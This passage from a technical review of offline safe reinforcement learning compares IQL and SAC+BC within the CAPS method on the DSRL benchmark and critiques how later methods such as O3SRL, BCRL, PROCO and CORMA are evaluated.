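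CAPS satisfies this condition if its cost critic is exact and its cost head is optimal. An action that passes the filter costs at most κ − C, and the fallback action costs Vᶜₜ(s), the least possible.

The bound also depends on how much chance can change future cost in a single step. Let ε be the largest difference in Vᶜ between two states that could follow the same state and action. The policy's expected remaining cost is then at most

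max{Vᶜₜ(s), κ − C} + (T − t)ε.

In a deterministic environment, ε is zero. If some policy can meet the limit from the starting state, CAPS will then meet it too.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where only one cost remains and the bound follows directly. At an earlier step, the condition on the chosen action limits the average cost over the possible next states. No next state's cost can exceed that average by more than ε, so each step adds at most ε to the bound.

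The extra term is necessary because an action with a random outcome can push the expected total cost over the limit even when every estimate is correct. Suppose the limit is again 20 and the episode has cost 12 so far. An action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest future cost is 0 or to one where it is 16. The average is 8, so the action passes. If the episode reaches the second state, the total is 28. If it reaches the first, 8 remains under the limit, and choosing actions by the reward head may use all of it, for a total of 20. The expected total is then 24.

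The guarantee becomes weak in long, random tasks. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the extra term is 100. Chemingui and colleagues suggest choosing κ to allow for this term, but no positive κ can offset an extra 100 when the true limit is 20. They write that ε is small in most of their test environments but don't give its values.

Assuming a perfect cost critic leaves a larger gap in the proof. Chemingui and colleagues note that the proof extends easily to a bounded error. If every relevant estimate is wrong by at most δ, an action that passes the filter may cost up to δ more than estimated, and the fallback may choose an action that costs up to 2δ more than the lowest-cost one. Repeating the proof with these errors adds up to 2δ per step, so an error of 0.1 could add 200 over 1,000 steps in the worst case. The log can't be used to establish δ for actions far from the data.

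The trained critics differ from those in the theorem in other ways. The theorem uses undiscounted costs and a separate critic function for each time step, whereas the experiments used a discount of 0.99 and the printed training objectives have no time input. With IQL, a τ of 0.7 or 0.5 also doesn't give the lowest achievable cost, even with unlimited data.

Training also does not guarantee an optimal cost head. Sharing a network body lets the SAC+BC heads earn much more reward than separate networks do, but it can make the cost head worse at avoiding cost. In CarCircle2, where a simulated car drives around a circle, a separately trained SAC+BC cost policy incurred no cost. The shared cost head, running alone, incurred an average cost of 176 per episode, above the limits of 20, 40 and 80 used in the main tests.

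## The direct comparison on 38 safety tasks

The CAPS experiments are the most direct test of IQL and SAC+BC on data with costs. Chemingui and colleagues trained both algorithms on the same logs, with the same two-headed network design and the same rule for switching between a reward policy and a cost policy. Differences in the results therefore come mostly from how each algorithm trains its critics and policies.

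### The logs behind the benchmark

The logs come from DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. DSRL covers three simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Cost limits in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | A simple robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or circles; five other robots run under a speed limit | 20, 40, 80 |
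| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs down a corridor or circles | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives on easy, medium or hard roads in light, medium or dense traffic | 10, 20, 40 |

For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulator, gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. The recorded behaviour therefore ranges from cautious to reckless. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a scripted driver drove. They then removed many trajectories whose total reward and cost nearly matched those of others. Over 75,000 trajectories remain, with the number per task ranging from 651 for CarRun to 5,728 for AntCircle.

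This spread makes the logs easier to learn from than one cautious operator's records would be. Some good trajectories are also due to luck. Many Safety-Gymnasium tasks randomize the layout, and a robot that starts with a clear path to its goal earns a high reward with zero cost.

### How the scoring works

DSRL reports two numbers for a policy with average return R and average episode cost C:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min), and normalised cost = C / κ.

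Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, so a normalised reward above 1 means the policy's return was higher than any in the dataset. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and rewards are compared only among safe policies.

Chemingui and colleagues tested each method at three cost limits with three random seeds and twenty episodes per combination, or 180 episodes per task. They averaged the normalised costs over all three limits before applying the threshold of 1, so a policy can count as safe even if it exceeds the tightest limit. For example, a policy that always incurs a cost of 15 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. These average 0.875, so the policy counts as safe.

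### IQL passes on 34 tasks and SAC+BC on 30

The table gives the number of safe tasks and the mean normalised reward in each simulator. CPQ marks unfamiliar actions as unsafe. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired return and cost.

| Method | Safe tasks | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS with IQL | 34 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
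| CAPS with SAC+BC | 30 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| CPQ | 20 | 0.28 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| CDT | 18 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Imitation of the whole log | 10 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Chemingui and colleagues describe CDT as the best earlier method, safe on 19 tasks. In their printed results, CDT is safe on 18 tasks and CPQ on 20, but nine of CPQ's 20 are driving tasks on which its reward is negative.

IQL's lead of 34 safe tasks to 30 is fairly weak evidence that it is safer than SAC+BC. IQL alone is safe on six tasks and SAC+BC alone on two. If each were equally likely to be the safe one when they differ, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. Three of SAC+BC's failures are also narrow, with normalised costs between 1.17 and 1.23.

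On the 28 tasks where both are safe, IQL earns more reward on 12, SAC+BC earns more on 12, and they tie on four. IQL leads by an average of 0.17 where it earns more, and SAC+BC by 0.06. Much of IQL's larger average lead comes from two driving tasks, where it scores 0.66 and 0.45 and SAC+BC scores 0.13 and 0.10. In the Bullet tasks, the two earn about the same reward, but SAC+BC has an average cost of 0.29, against 0.79 for IQL.

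Excluding SAC+BC, the paper reports that the IQL version has the highest reward among safe methods on 18 tasks. On nine of these, none of the five baselines is safe, so IQL wins because it is the only safe method in the comparison. One of the nine is CarButton2, where its reward is −0.08.

The comparison also lacks a strong simple baseline. Liu and colleagues tested a method that imitates only the trajectories that respect the limit, and it passed on 31 of the 38 tasks. Its mean rewards are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.18, close to both CAPS versions except in driving, but it needs retraining for every limit. The figures come from different experiments, and repeating an experiment can change the number of tasks passed by about three or four. CDT, for example, passes on 21 tasks in Liu and colleagues' runs and on 18 in the CAPS paper.

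On the HalfCheetah task, CDT took about 154 minutes to train. The two-headed versions of CAPS took 24 minutes with IQL and 44 with SAC+BC, and the eight-headed versions took 33 and 103 minutes. Extra heads add more training time with SAC+BC because each one needs its own sampled actions and gradients through the critics.

### The ranking changes with the limit

Chemingui and colleagues also counted safe tasks at single limits. The smaller number in each pair applies to Bullet and MetaDrive, and the larger one applies to Safety-Gymnasium.

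| Cost limits | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 and 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 and 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 and 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 and 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 and 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

IQL does better than SAC+BC at tight limits and worse at loose ones. IQL's overall figure of 34 is higher than its count at any single limit, because averaging hides some violations. At limits of 10 and 20, the strictest in the main test, IQL exceeds the limit on ten tasks.

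The number of heads also changes the ranking. In the printed results, IQL is safe on 35 tasks and SAC+BC on 32 with four heads. With eight heads, IQL is safe on 32 and SAC+BC on 33. Neither algorithm is clearly safer across all these settings.

### Failures start with the cost policy

CAPS switches to its cost head when the remaining budget runs low, so that head needs to be safe. Chemingui and colleagues also ran each head alone. The four tasks IQL fails in the main test are the four where its cost head incurs the most cost: DroneRun (72), CarCircle2 (59), CarCircle1 (35) and SwimmerVelocity (29). The four tasks where SAC+BC's cost head incurs the most cost are also among the tasks it fails.

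The strangest results are on DroneRun, where IQL's cost head incurs a cost of 72 per episode and its reward head only 32, so the fallback is more dangerous than the policy it replaces. CAPS incurs a cost of about 60 when the limit is 5 or 15, but only about 14 when the limit is 30, probably because the reward head stays in control for longer. A practitioner who sees a violation might tighten the limit, which would increase the cost on this task.

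The reward heads are not a substitute when run alone, because IQL's exceeds the strictest limit in the main test on 36 of 38 tasks and SAC+BC's exceeds it on 29. In the examples below, both also exceed the loosest limit.

| Task | Loosest limit | IQL reward head: reward, cost | SAC+BC reward head: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 80 | 0.73, 258 | 0.76, 276 |
| HopperVelocity | 80 | 0.33, 158 | 0.92, 531 |
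| HalfCheetahVelocity | 80 | 1.00, 251 | 0.98, 86 |
| BallRun | 40 | 1.17, 92 | 1.07, 87 |
| AntRun | 40 | 0.97, 146 | 0.70, 75 |

The highest cost of any recorded HopperVelocity trajectory is 250, less than half the cost SAC+BC's reward head incurs. Staying near the data is not enough to keep either algorithm within a cost limit, because many of the recorded trajectories exceed it.

### When each policy has its own network

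The result most directly relevant to unseen actions comes from an ablation. Chemingui and colleagues trained the two policies as separate agents instead of as two heads on a shared network body, then applied the same switching rule.

| | SAC+BC, shared | SAC+BC, separate | IQL, shared | IQL, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Mean reward, Bullet | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
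| Mean reward, MetaDrive | 0.31 | −0.04 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Safe tasks | 30 | 33 | 34 | 33 |

SAC+BC collapses and IQL barely changes. Some of the individual entries behind these averages contain errors. The separate SAC+BC version's reward on Walker2dVelocity is printed as 0.75, but the printed average of 0.00 fits only if the entry is about 0.05, which is also what the reward agent for that task scores when it runs alone. Even with the 0.75, SAC+BC's average would be only 0.04. IQL's results on the speed-limit tasks have a similar problem, so the averages are a better guide than single rows.

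Part of the drop is expected, because a policy trained only to minimise cost is not optimised for reward. IQL's separate cost agents still earn some reward. On AntVelocity, IQL's cost agent scores 0.84 because it imitates low-cost actions from a log in which the robot was usually running forwards. The SAC+BC cost agent can move away from those actions and scores −0.64.

But the separate SAC+BC reward agents also fail, even though they are trained only on reward. On AntVelocity, the separate reward agent scores −0.78, while the shared reward head scores 0.97. The shared SAC+BC reward head scores higher than the separate agent on 30 of the 38 tasks. For IQL, the shared head scores higher on only 11.

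### Passing by standing still or crashing

The collapsed version of SAC+BC is safe on 33 tasks, three more than the working version and as many as IQL with separate networks. On 21 of those 33 tasks, its normalised reward is zero or negative.

The driving tasks show how such an agent passes. In light traffic on easy roads, the separate cost agent runs for the full 1,000 steps with no cost and a slightly negative return, so the car presumably hardly moves. In seven of the nine driving tasks, its episodes end after 18 to 311 steps on average, with an average cost of exactly 1. MetaDrive adds cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding, so the car most likely has an accident that ends the episode. It still counts as safe, because a cost of 1 is far below the limits of 10, 20 and 40.

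The same thing may explain CPQ's nine passes in MetaDrive. One unit of cost per episode gives an average normalised cost of 0.06 over the three limits, and CPQ's values lie between 0.05 and 0.08.

A count of safe tasks therefore needs a minimum reward beside it. Imitation of safe trajectories could supply one: a method that passes with less reward than this simple baseline has gained little. For driving, the share of episodes that end in an accident would also help, because the cost limit doesn't reflect how serious an accident is.

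### A success outside the data

HalfCheetahVelocity is the exception to SAC+BC's collapse. SAC+BC's separate reward agent earns a return of 4,489, a normalised reward of 1.60, while IQL's reward policies earn about 2,800 and score 1.00 with either kind of network. Nothing in the log comes close to 1.60, so the agent must have found actions, or at least long sequences of them, that the recorded policies never used, and the critic must have correctly rated them higher.

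It also incurs a cost of 976 over 1,000 steps, so it runs above the speed limit nearly all the time. The highest recorded cost is 250. This agent would be excellent if only reward counted, but it is useless under any of the limits in the test.

The BC term is weak on this task if the released code follows the printed objective. It should be similarly weak on AntVelocity, where returns are of a similar size, but the separate reward agent scores −0.78 there. The same freedom to depart from the data produced the best return on one robot and one of the worst on another, and a practitioner could not have predicted which from the logs alone.

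IQL can also exceed the best recorded return, as its score of 1.17 on BallRun shows. It can do this by stitching together parts of different recorded trajectories, which doesn't require a critic that is accurate far from the data.

### Why a shared network might help SAC+BC

Chemingui and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critics. They say that in SAC+BC, separate actors lead to different critic updates that degrade performance, and a shared body stabilises those updates. IQL's critics are the same with either design. This fits the feedback between actor and critic described earlier and explains why only SAC+BC collapses, but not why sharing a body should improve the actor's actions.

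A possible reason is that the shared body receives two BC losses. The reward and cost heads often pull it in different directions, but both BC terms pull it towards the same recorded actions. In the extreme case, both heads must output the same action m. Suppose the recorded actions average 0, the reward critic has a slope of 4, and the negated cost critic has a slope of −3. Trained separately with a BC weight of 1, the reward actor would choose 2 and the cost actor −1.5, so they would end up at opposite boundaries of the allowed range. Trained together, they maximise 4m − 3m − 2m², apart from a constant, and choose m = 0.25. Real heads can output different actions, so the effect in CAPS would be weaker.

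HalfCheetahVelocity supports this second explanation. Sharing lowers the reward policy's score there from 1.60 to 0.98 and its cost from 976 to 86, bringing both back within the range of the log. A stronger pull towards recorded actions would have this effect. More stable critics alone would not obviously make a successful policy lose more than a third of its return.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence. It presents a later method, O3SRL, which trains a single policy on reward minus weighted cost and picks the weight from a short list as training proceeds. The policy has no second head, so there is only one BC loss. The paper compares TD3+BC and IQL inside this method on four Bullet tasks with a cost limit of 5.

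| Task | O3SRL with TD3+BC: reward, cost | O3SRL with IQL: reward, cost | Separate SAC+BC reward agent in the CAPS tests: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.62, 0.06 | 0.54, 0.06 | 0.87 |
| CarCircle | 0.66, 0.11 | 0.63, 0.10 | 0.85 |
| DroneCircle | 0.49, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.03 | −0.20 |
| AntCircle | 0.48, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.06 | 0.03 |

TD3+BC is safe on all four tasks and gets more reward than IQL on each, including DroneCircle and AntCircle, where the separate SAC+BC agents collapsed. An actor-critic with a BC term can therefore work without a shared body. The strength of the BC term is a plausible cause of the difference, because the original TD3+BC rescales the critic with the 2.5 rule, while the CAPS paper states a fixed weight of 1. But the two setups also differ in the actor, the reward and the training procedure, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

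The two explanations are compatible, since a weak BC term would let the actor damage the critic, but they lead to different advice. If sharing itself helps, SAC+BC should always have a second head, whereas if the BC term was too weak, a larger weight should fix the separate agents. Retraining those agents with the BC weight doubled, or with the 2.5 rule, would test this directly and take under an hour per run.

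## Using the two as comparison points for a new method

Recent papers on offline safe reinforcement learning seldom compare a new method against IQL or SAC+BC on its own. They compare against CAPS, usually the IQL version, and use IQL or TD3+BC as the learner inside their own methods. IQL and SAC+BC would still be natural comparison points, because both are simple and they handle unseen actions in opposite ways.

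### What four recent papers compare against

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this. O3SRL, from Chemingui and colleagues, adjusts a penalty on cost as it trains. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) introduces BCRL, which gives IQL the remaining cost budget as an extra input. PROCO, from Xue and colleagues, generates artificial violations for logs that contain none. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) trains a sequence model to respect several cost limits at once.

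| Baseline | O3SRL | BCRL | PROCO | CORMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IQL, SAC+BC or TD3+BC | no | no | no | no |
| CAPS | with IQL | with IQL | with IQL | yes, learner not named in the main text |
| CCAC, an actor-critic that takes the limit as an input | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CDT | yes | yes | yes | adapted |
| Imitation of safe data | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BEAR with a Lagrange multiplier | yes | no | no | yes |
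| CPQ | yes | yes | no | no |
| COptiDICE, which reweights the recorded data | yes | yes | no | no |

All four lists include CAPS, but none mentions the SAC+BC version. Four papers are too few to establish what the field does, and O3SRL and CAPS share several authors. Still, these papers suggest that the two algorithms are more commonly used as components of other methods than as comparison methods.

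Choosing the IQL version of CAPS is defensible because it passed more of the benchmark tasks overall. But the SAC+BC version did better at the loosest limits, so comparing a new method only with the IQL version may leave out the stronger baseline at those limits.

### What the pair can isolate

Suppose a new wrapper (a method that adds a cost limit to an existing learner) beats CAPS when both use SAC+BC. The wrapper may be better at keeping cost within the limit, or it may just happen to keep the actor closer to the data, as the shared network body in CAPS seems to do. IQL's critic never evaluates the actor's actions during training, so a similar gain with IQL would count against the second explanation.

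Conversely, a wrapper that helps only IQL may be compensating for a limit of advantage-weighted regression, which can't move the average action outside the recorded range. If the wrapper helps both learners, neither explanation alone accounts well for the result.

The most informative design therefore tests both the old and the new wrapper with IQL and with SAC+BC, giving four combinations. It can't rule out that an improvement comes from compensating for a weakness the two learners share. For example, both may average two good actions into a bad one, so a wrapper that rejects actions far from the data could help both without estimating costs any better.

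### BCRL changes the budget and keeps IQL

BCRL first trains a cost critic with IQL's two losses and a τ below 0.5, so that the critic approximates the lowest achievable cost. For each recorded state, it then draws a budget δ at random between the estimated cost of the recorded action and a maximum, and attaches δ to the state. A second IQL model learns reward values and a policy from these extended states.

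In the invented dataset, the recorded actions −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have future costs of 9, 8 and 7. With a budget of 7.5, only action 0.5 can appear in the training data, so the policy learns to imitate that action when the budget is small. CAPS uses the budget only at deployment.

The two methods also track the budget differently. CAPS subtracts each observed cost from the limit. For environments with random outcomes, BCRL uses

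δ′ = Vᶜ(s′) + (δ − Qᶜ(s, a)) / γ.

In the earlier example, CAPS could reach an expected total cost of 24 under a limit of 20. With 8 left in the budget, an action led with equal probability to a lowest future cost of 0 or 16. Under BCRL's rule, ignoring discounting, δ and Qᶜ are both 8, so the new budget is 0 if the lowest future cost is 0, and 16 if it is 16. The expected total is then 20, although an episode with the worse outcome still ends at 28.

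Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the expected discounted cost stays within the limit if the cost critic is exact. With a trained critic, the rule has a weakness because, unlike CAPS, it does not use the observed cost. If the policy takes a = 1 and the critic estimates a cost of 6 instead of 10, the new budget is about 4 too high, and later costs do not correct the error.

In their tests on the 38 tasks, this weakness did not prevent good results.

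| | CAPS with IQL | BCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks | 34 | 38 |
| Mean reward, Safety-Gymnasium | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Mean reward, Bullet | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mean reward, MetaDrive | 0.38 | 0.69 |

CAPS and BCRL both use IQL, so the learner can't explain the difference between them. CAPS exceeds the limit on the same four tasks as in its own paper. Nearly all of BCRL's gain in reward comes from the driving tasks, where it uses a simpler budget rule for deterministic environments, (δ − c) / γ. With the other rule, its mean reward on those tasks is 0.48. BCRL is safe on all 38 tasks with either rule, so the safety result doesn't depend on which one is used.

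The results depend on the expectiles. The main results match ablation runs with reward and cost expectiles of 0.6 and 0.3 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 0.5 and 0.2 on Bullet tasks. On BallRun, raising the reward expectile from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.30, and raising the cost expectile from 0.2 to 0.3 has almost the same effect. CAPS lists 0.7 for both expectiles on the Bullet tasks, so a fair comparison would search the same range of expectiles for CAPS.

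The same paper shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. LSPC, the latent-policy method of Koirala and colleagues, was safe on only 20 of the 38 tasks when Brahmanage and Kumar tested the final policy. The original LSPC experiments had tested a policy every 20,000 steps over a million steps, giving up to 50 candidates per run. When Brahmanage and Kumar also picked the best checkpoint in the simulator, which someone with only a log can't do, LSPC was safe in every environment they compared.

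They also trained on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait and tested the policies in crowded scenarios where the surrounding ships replayed their recorded routes. The cost measured how often the ship came within 555 metres of another vessel.

| | Reached the goal | Share of time too close to another ship |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 100% | 30% |
| CAPS | 73% | 23% |
| BCRL | 88% | 26% |

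BCRL reached the goal more often, but CAPS kept its distance better. Which is better depends on how much a missed goal matters compared with a close encounter.

### PROCO uses each host as its own baseline

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They then had a large language model write a cost function from a verbal description of each safety rule, with instructions to make the function stricter than the rule. They kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check these functions.

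PROCO also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It uses this model to simulate a few steps ahead from recorded states, and keeps the trajectories that the cost function marks as unsafe. A critic trained on this data estimates whether a state will lead to a violation and replaces the host method's cost critic.

They added PROCO to CAPS, LSPC and FISOR, a method that aims for no violations at all.

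| Host | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Mean reward without | Mean reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS with IQL | 1 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

This design is strong because the host stays the same and only PROCO changes. PROCO greatly improves safety but also greatly reduces reward. CAPS is safe with PROCO on 12 tasks, but on six of them its normalised reward is 0.05 or less. On HalfCheetahVelocity, its reward falls from 0.98 to 0.00, so the robot has presumably almost stopped running.

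Walker2dVelocity is the only task that CAPS passes without PROCO. Adding PROCO raises CAPS's normalised cost on this task from 0.39 to 2.83 and lowers its reward from 0.78 to 0.53, so the additional data can also make a policy less safe.

Xue and colleagues class FISOR and LSPC as methods that use IQL, and their CAPS host is also the IQL version, so success with these three hosts is less general than it sounds. A SAC+BC actor could move towards actions that the simulated trajectories do not cover or for which the learned model is wrong. Repeating the CAPS experiment with the SAC+BC version would test whether it does.

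### Adapting CAPS to several limits

Ni and colleagues tested methods on ten tasks with two or three constraints each. The agent must avoid collisions or stay inside a boundary, and it must not move too fast. Eight tasks also set a minimum speed. A method passes a task only if it meets every constraint.

CAPS passed seven of the ten tasks and CORMA passed all ten. On the seven that both passed, CORMA scored 3 to 8 points higher on a reward scale of 0 to 100. CORMA predicts actions with Mamba, a sequence model whose computing time grows linearly with input length. CORMA also has a separate expert network for each constraint and combines the networks' predictions of the achievable reward.

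The CAPS result is hard to interpret because CAPS was designed for a single cost. Its fallback picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, so with several costs someone has to choose which one to minimise. For example, slowing down helps a robot that has almost used up its speeding budget, but it may break the minimum-speed limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar outline a different extension for BCRL, which allows only actions that fit every budget. This can also fail, because the robot may be able to meet each limit separately but have no action that meets them all. For example, if an obstacle is ahead, braking may break the minimum-speed limit and continuing may cause a collision. A CAPS score on tasks like these partly measures how well the researchers adapted CAPS, so the adaptation belongs in the description of the experiment.

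Ni and colleagues also tested CORMA with a Transformer in place of Mamba. That version passed six of the ten tasks, so CORMA's advantage comes partly from the sequence model, not only from how it combines the constraints.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

These examples, together with the earlier results on SAC+BC, suggest seven steps.

1. **Use the same logs and several cost limits.** A method can lead at a tight limit and fall behind at a loose one, as the two CAPS versions do.
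2. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** This covers the number of settings tried, the number of simulator episodes and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Otherwise the new method may win because its authors searched longer.
3. **State the exact SAC+BC variant.** Brahmanage and Kumar cite Fujimoto and Gu's paper for SAC+BC, although the algorithm it introduced was TD3+BC. A reader needs the full actor and critic losses, including the scale of Q, because a BC term on the wrong scale can turn a good baseline into a poor one.
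4. **Run each learner without a constraint and with a simple one.** The plain run shows whether the learner works on the log at all and how much reward the limit costs. A fixed penalty shows whether a more elaborate wrapper is necessary.
5. **Report reward beside safety.** With imitation of safe trajectories as the minimum, a robot that stands still no longer counts as a success.
6. **Report every seed.** A safe average can include an unsafe policy. Small differences in the number of safe tasks are also weak evidence. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report 35 safe tasks out of 38, one more than CAPS with IQL, which is within the variation between repeated experiments.
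7. **Put the same learner under the old and new wrappers.** Without this step, an improvement from changing the learner looks like an improvement from the wrapper. Using both IQL and SAC+BC gives the four combinations described above.

### O3SRL against CAPS, step by step

O3SRL is a good test of this procedure because Chemingui and colleagues published enough ablations to check most of the steps. It trains on the modified reward

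r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ),

where λ is the penalty weight. At κ = 5 and γ = 0.99, the policy has an allowance of 0.05 cost per step. If it spends more than that, a larger λ makes its value lower.

After every ten updates, a bandit algorithm called EXP3 picks one of five values of λ between 0 and 5. It favours weights under which the policy has a low estimated value, so overspending leads to heavier penalties. This avoids a separate procedure for evaluating each policy, but it still needs value estimates, which can be wrong for unseen actions.

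The version of O3SRL analysed in the proof returns a random mixture of all the policies from training. A mixture can solve the earlier problem in which no fixed penalty selected the medium policy. Using the fast policy in a third of episodes and the slow one in the rest gives an average reward of 80 at an average cost of 20, while the medium policy's reward is 78. The practical version keeps only the last policy, so the proof does not cover it.

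In the main test, O3SRL with TD3+BC was safe on all eight Bullet tasks at a limit of 5, and CAPS with IQL was safe on six. O3SRL got higher reward on five of those six.

O3SRL's advantage over CAPS seems to shrink as the limit loosens. With the same logs and a limit of 5, O3SRL scores 0.62 on BallCircle and 0.49 on DroneCircle, while CAPS scores 0.33 and 0.36. At a limit of 20, O3SRL scores 0.69 and 0.53. In Brahmanage and Kumar's tests, CAPS averages 0.69 and 0.55 over limits of 10, 20 and 40. These figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is only approximate.

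A likely reason is that CAPS is too cautious at the tight limit. On the four Circle tasks, it uses at most 3% of its budget. Unlike CAPS, O3SRL also has to be retrained for each new limit.

On seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 10, O3SRL was safe on six and CAPS on five. On the four tasks where both were safe, each earned more reward than the other on two.

O3SRL's perfect record depends on its settings. It becomes unsafe on DroneRun if the largest penalty weight is 2 instead of 5, if the weights are evenly spaced, or if the bandit acts after every update or every hundred updates. The ablations that support the chosen settings use the same tasks as the main test. For CAPS, Chemingui and colleagues used the released code and do not describe a comparable search for settings in the main text.

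The paper names the variant, TD3+BC, and gives the constant of 2.5, so a reader can reproduce the balance between the critic and the BC term. It also describes clipping the largest rewards and rescaling the rest to at most 0.9, which matters because the size of rewards determines how strict a given λ is.

Chemingui and colleagues tested fixed penalty weights on DroneCircle. With the lowest weight, zero, the method is plain TD3+BC, and the policy earned a reward of 0.90 at a cost of about 91 per episode. Meeting the cost limit of 5 therefore left O3SRL with just over half of that reward.

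| Limit | Second-highest fixed weight: reward, normalised cost | O3SRL: reward, normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.49, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.52, 0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A well-chosen fixed penalty is almost as good as O3SRL at the tight limit. But that penalty is hard to choose in advance, because the next lower weight exceeds the limit in all three cases.

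The plain run is further evidence that the separate SAC+BC agents in the CAPS experiments collapsed more because of the weight on Q than because they lacked a second head. On this task, the separate agent trained only for reward scored −0.20. The random actor and the reward clipping could also explain part of the difference between that score and the plain run's.

O3SRL's rewards range from 0.25 to 0.96, so it does not pass by standing still. Imitating safe trajectories, the simple baseline, passes only one of the eight tasks at this limit, so O3SRL clearly improves on it.

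**Seeds.** On DroneRun, O3SRL's normalised cost over three seeds has a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, this is the largest standard deviation possible for three seeds with that mean. Two seeds must therefore have had costs near zero, and the third about twice the limit. The task counts as safe because the mean is below 1, but a practitioner who trained only one policy could have got the unsafe one. Over six seeds, the mean is 0.74, which is also below 1.

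The main comparison changes both the wrapper and the learner, from CAPS with IQL to O3SRL with TD3+BC. The additional IQL runs on the four Circle tasks use the same learner as CAPS, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Wrapper and learner | Mean reward on the Circle tasks |
|---|---|
| CAPS with IQL | 0.36 |
| O3SRL with IQL | 0.50 |
| O3SRL with TD3+BC | 0.56 |

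About 70% of the gain remains when both wrappers use IQL, and the rest appears only after the switch to TD3+BC. The wrapper therefore makes a difference on these tasks, but a smaller one than the headline comparison suggests. The comparison is missing a run of CAPS with TD3+BC, or with SAC+BC under the 2.5 rule, at a limit of 5, which would show whether CAPS gains as much from the change of learner as O3SRL does.
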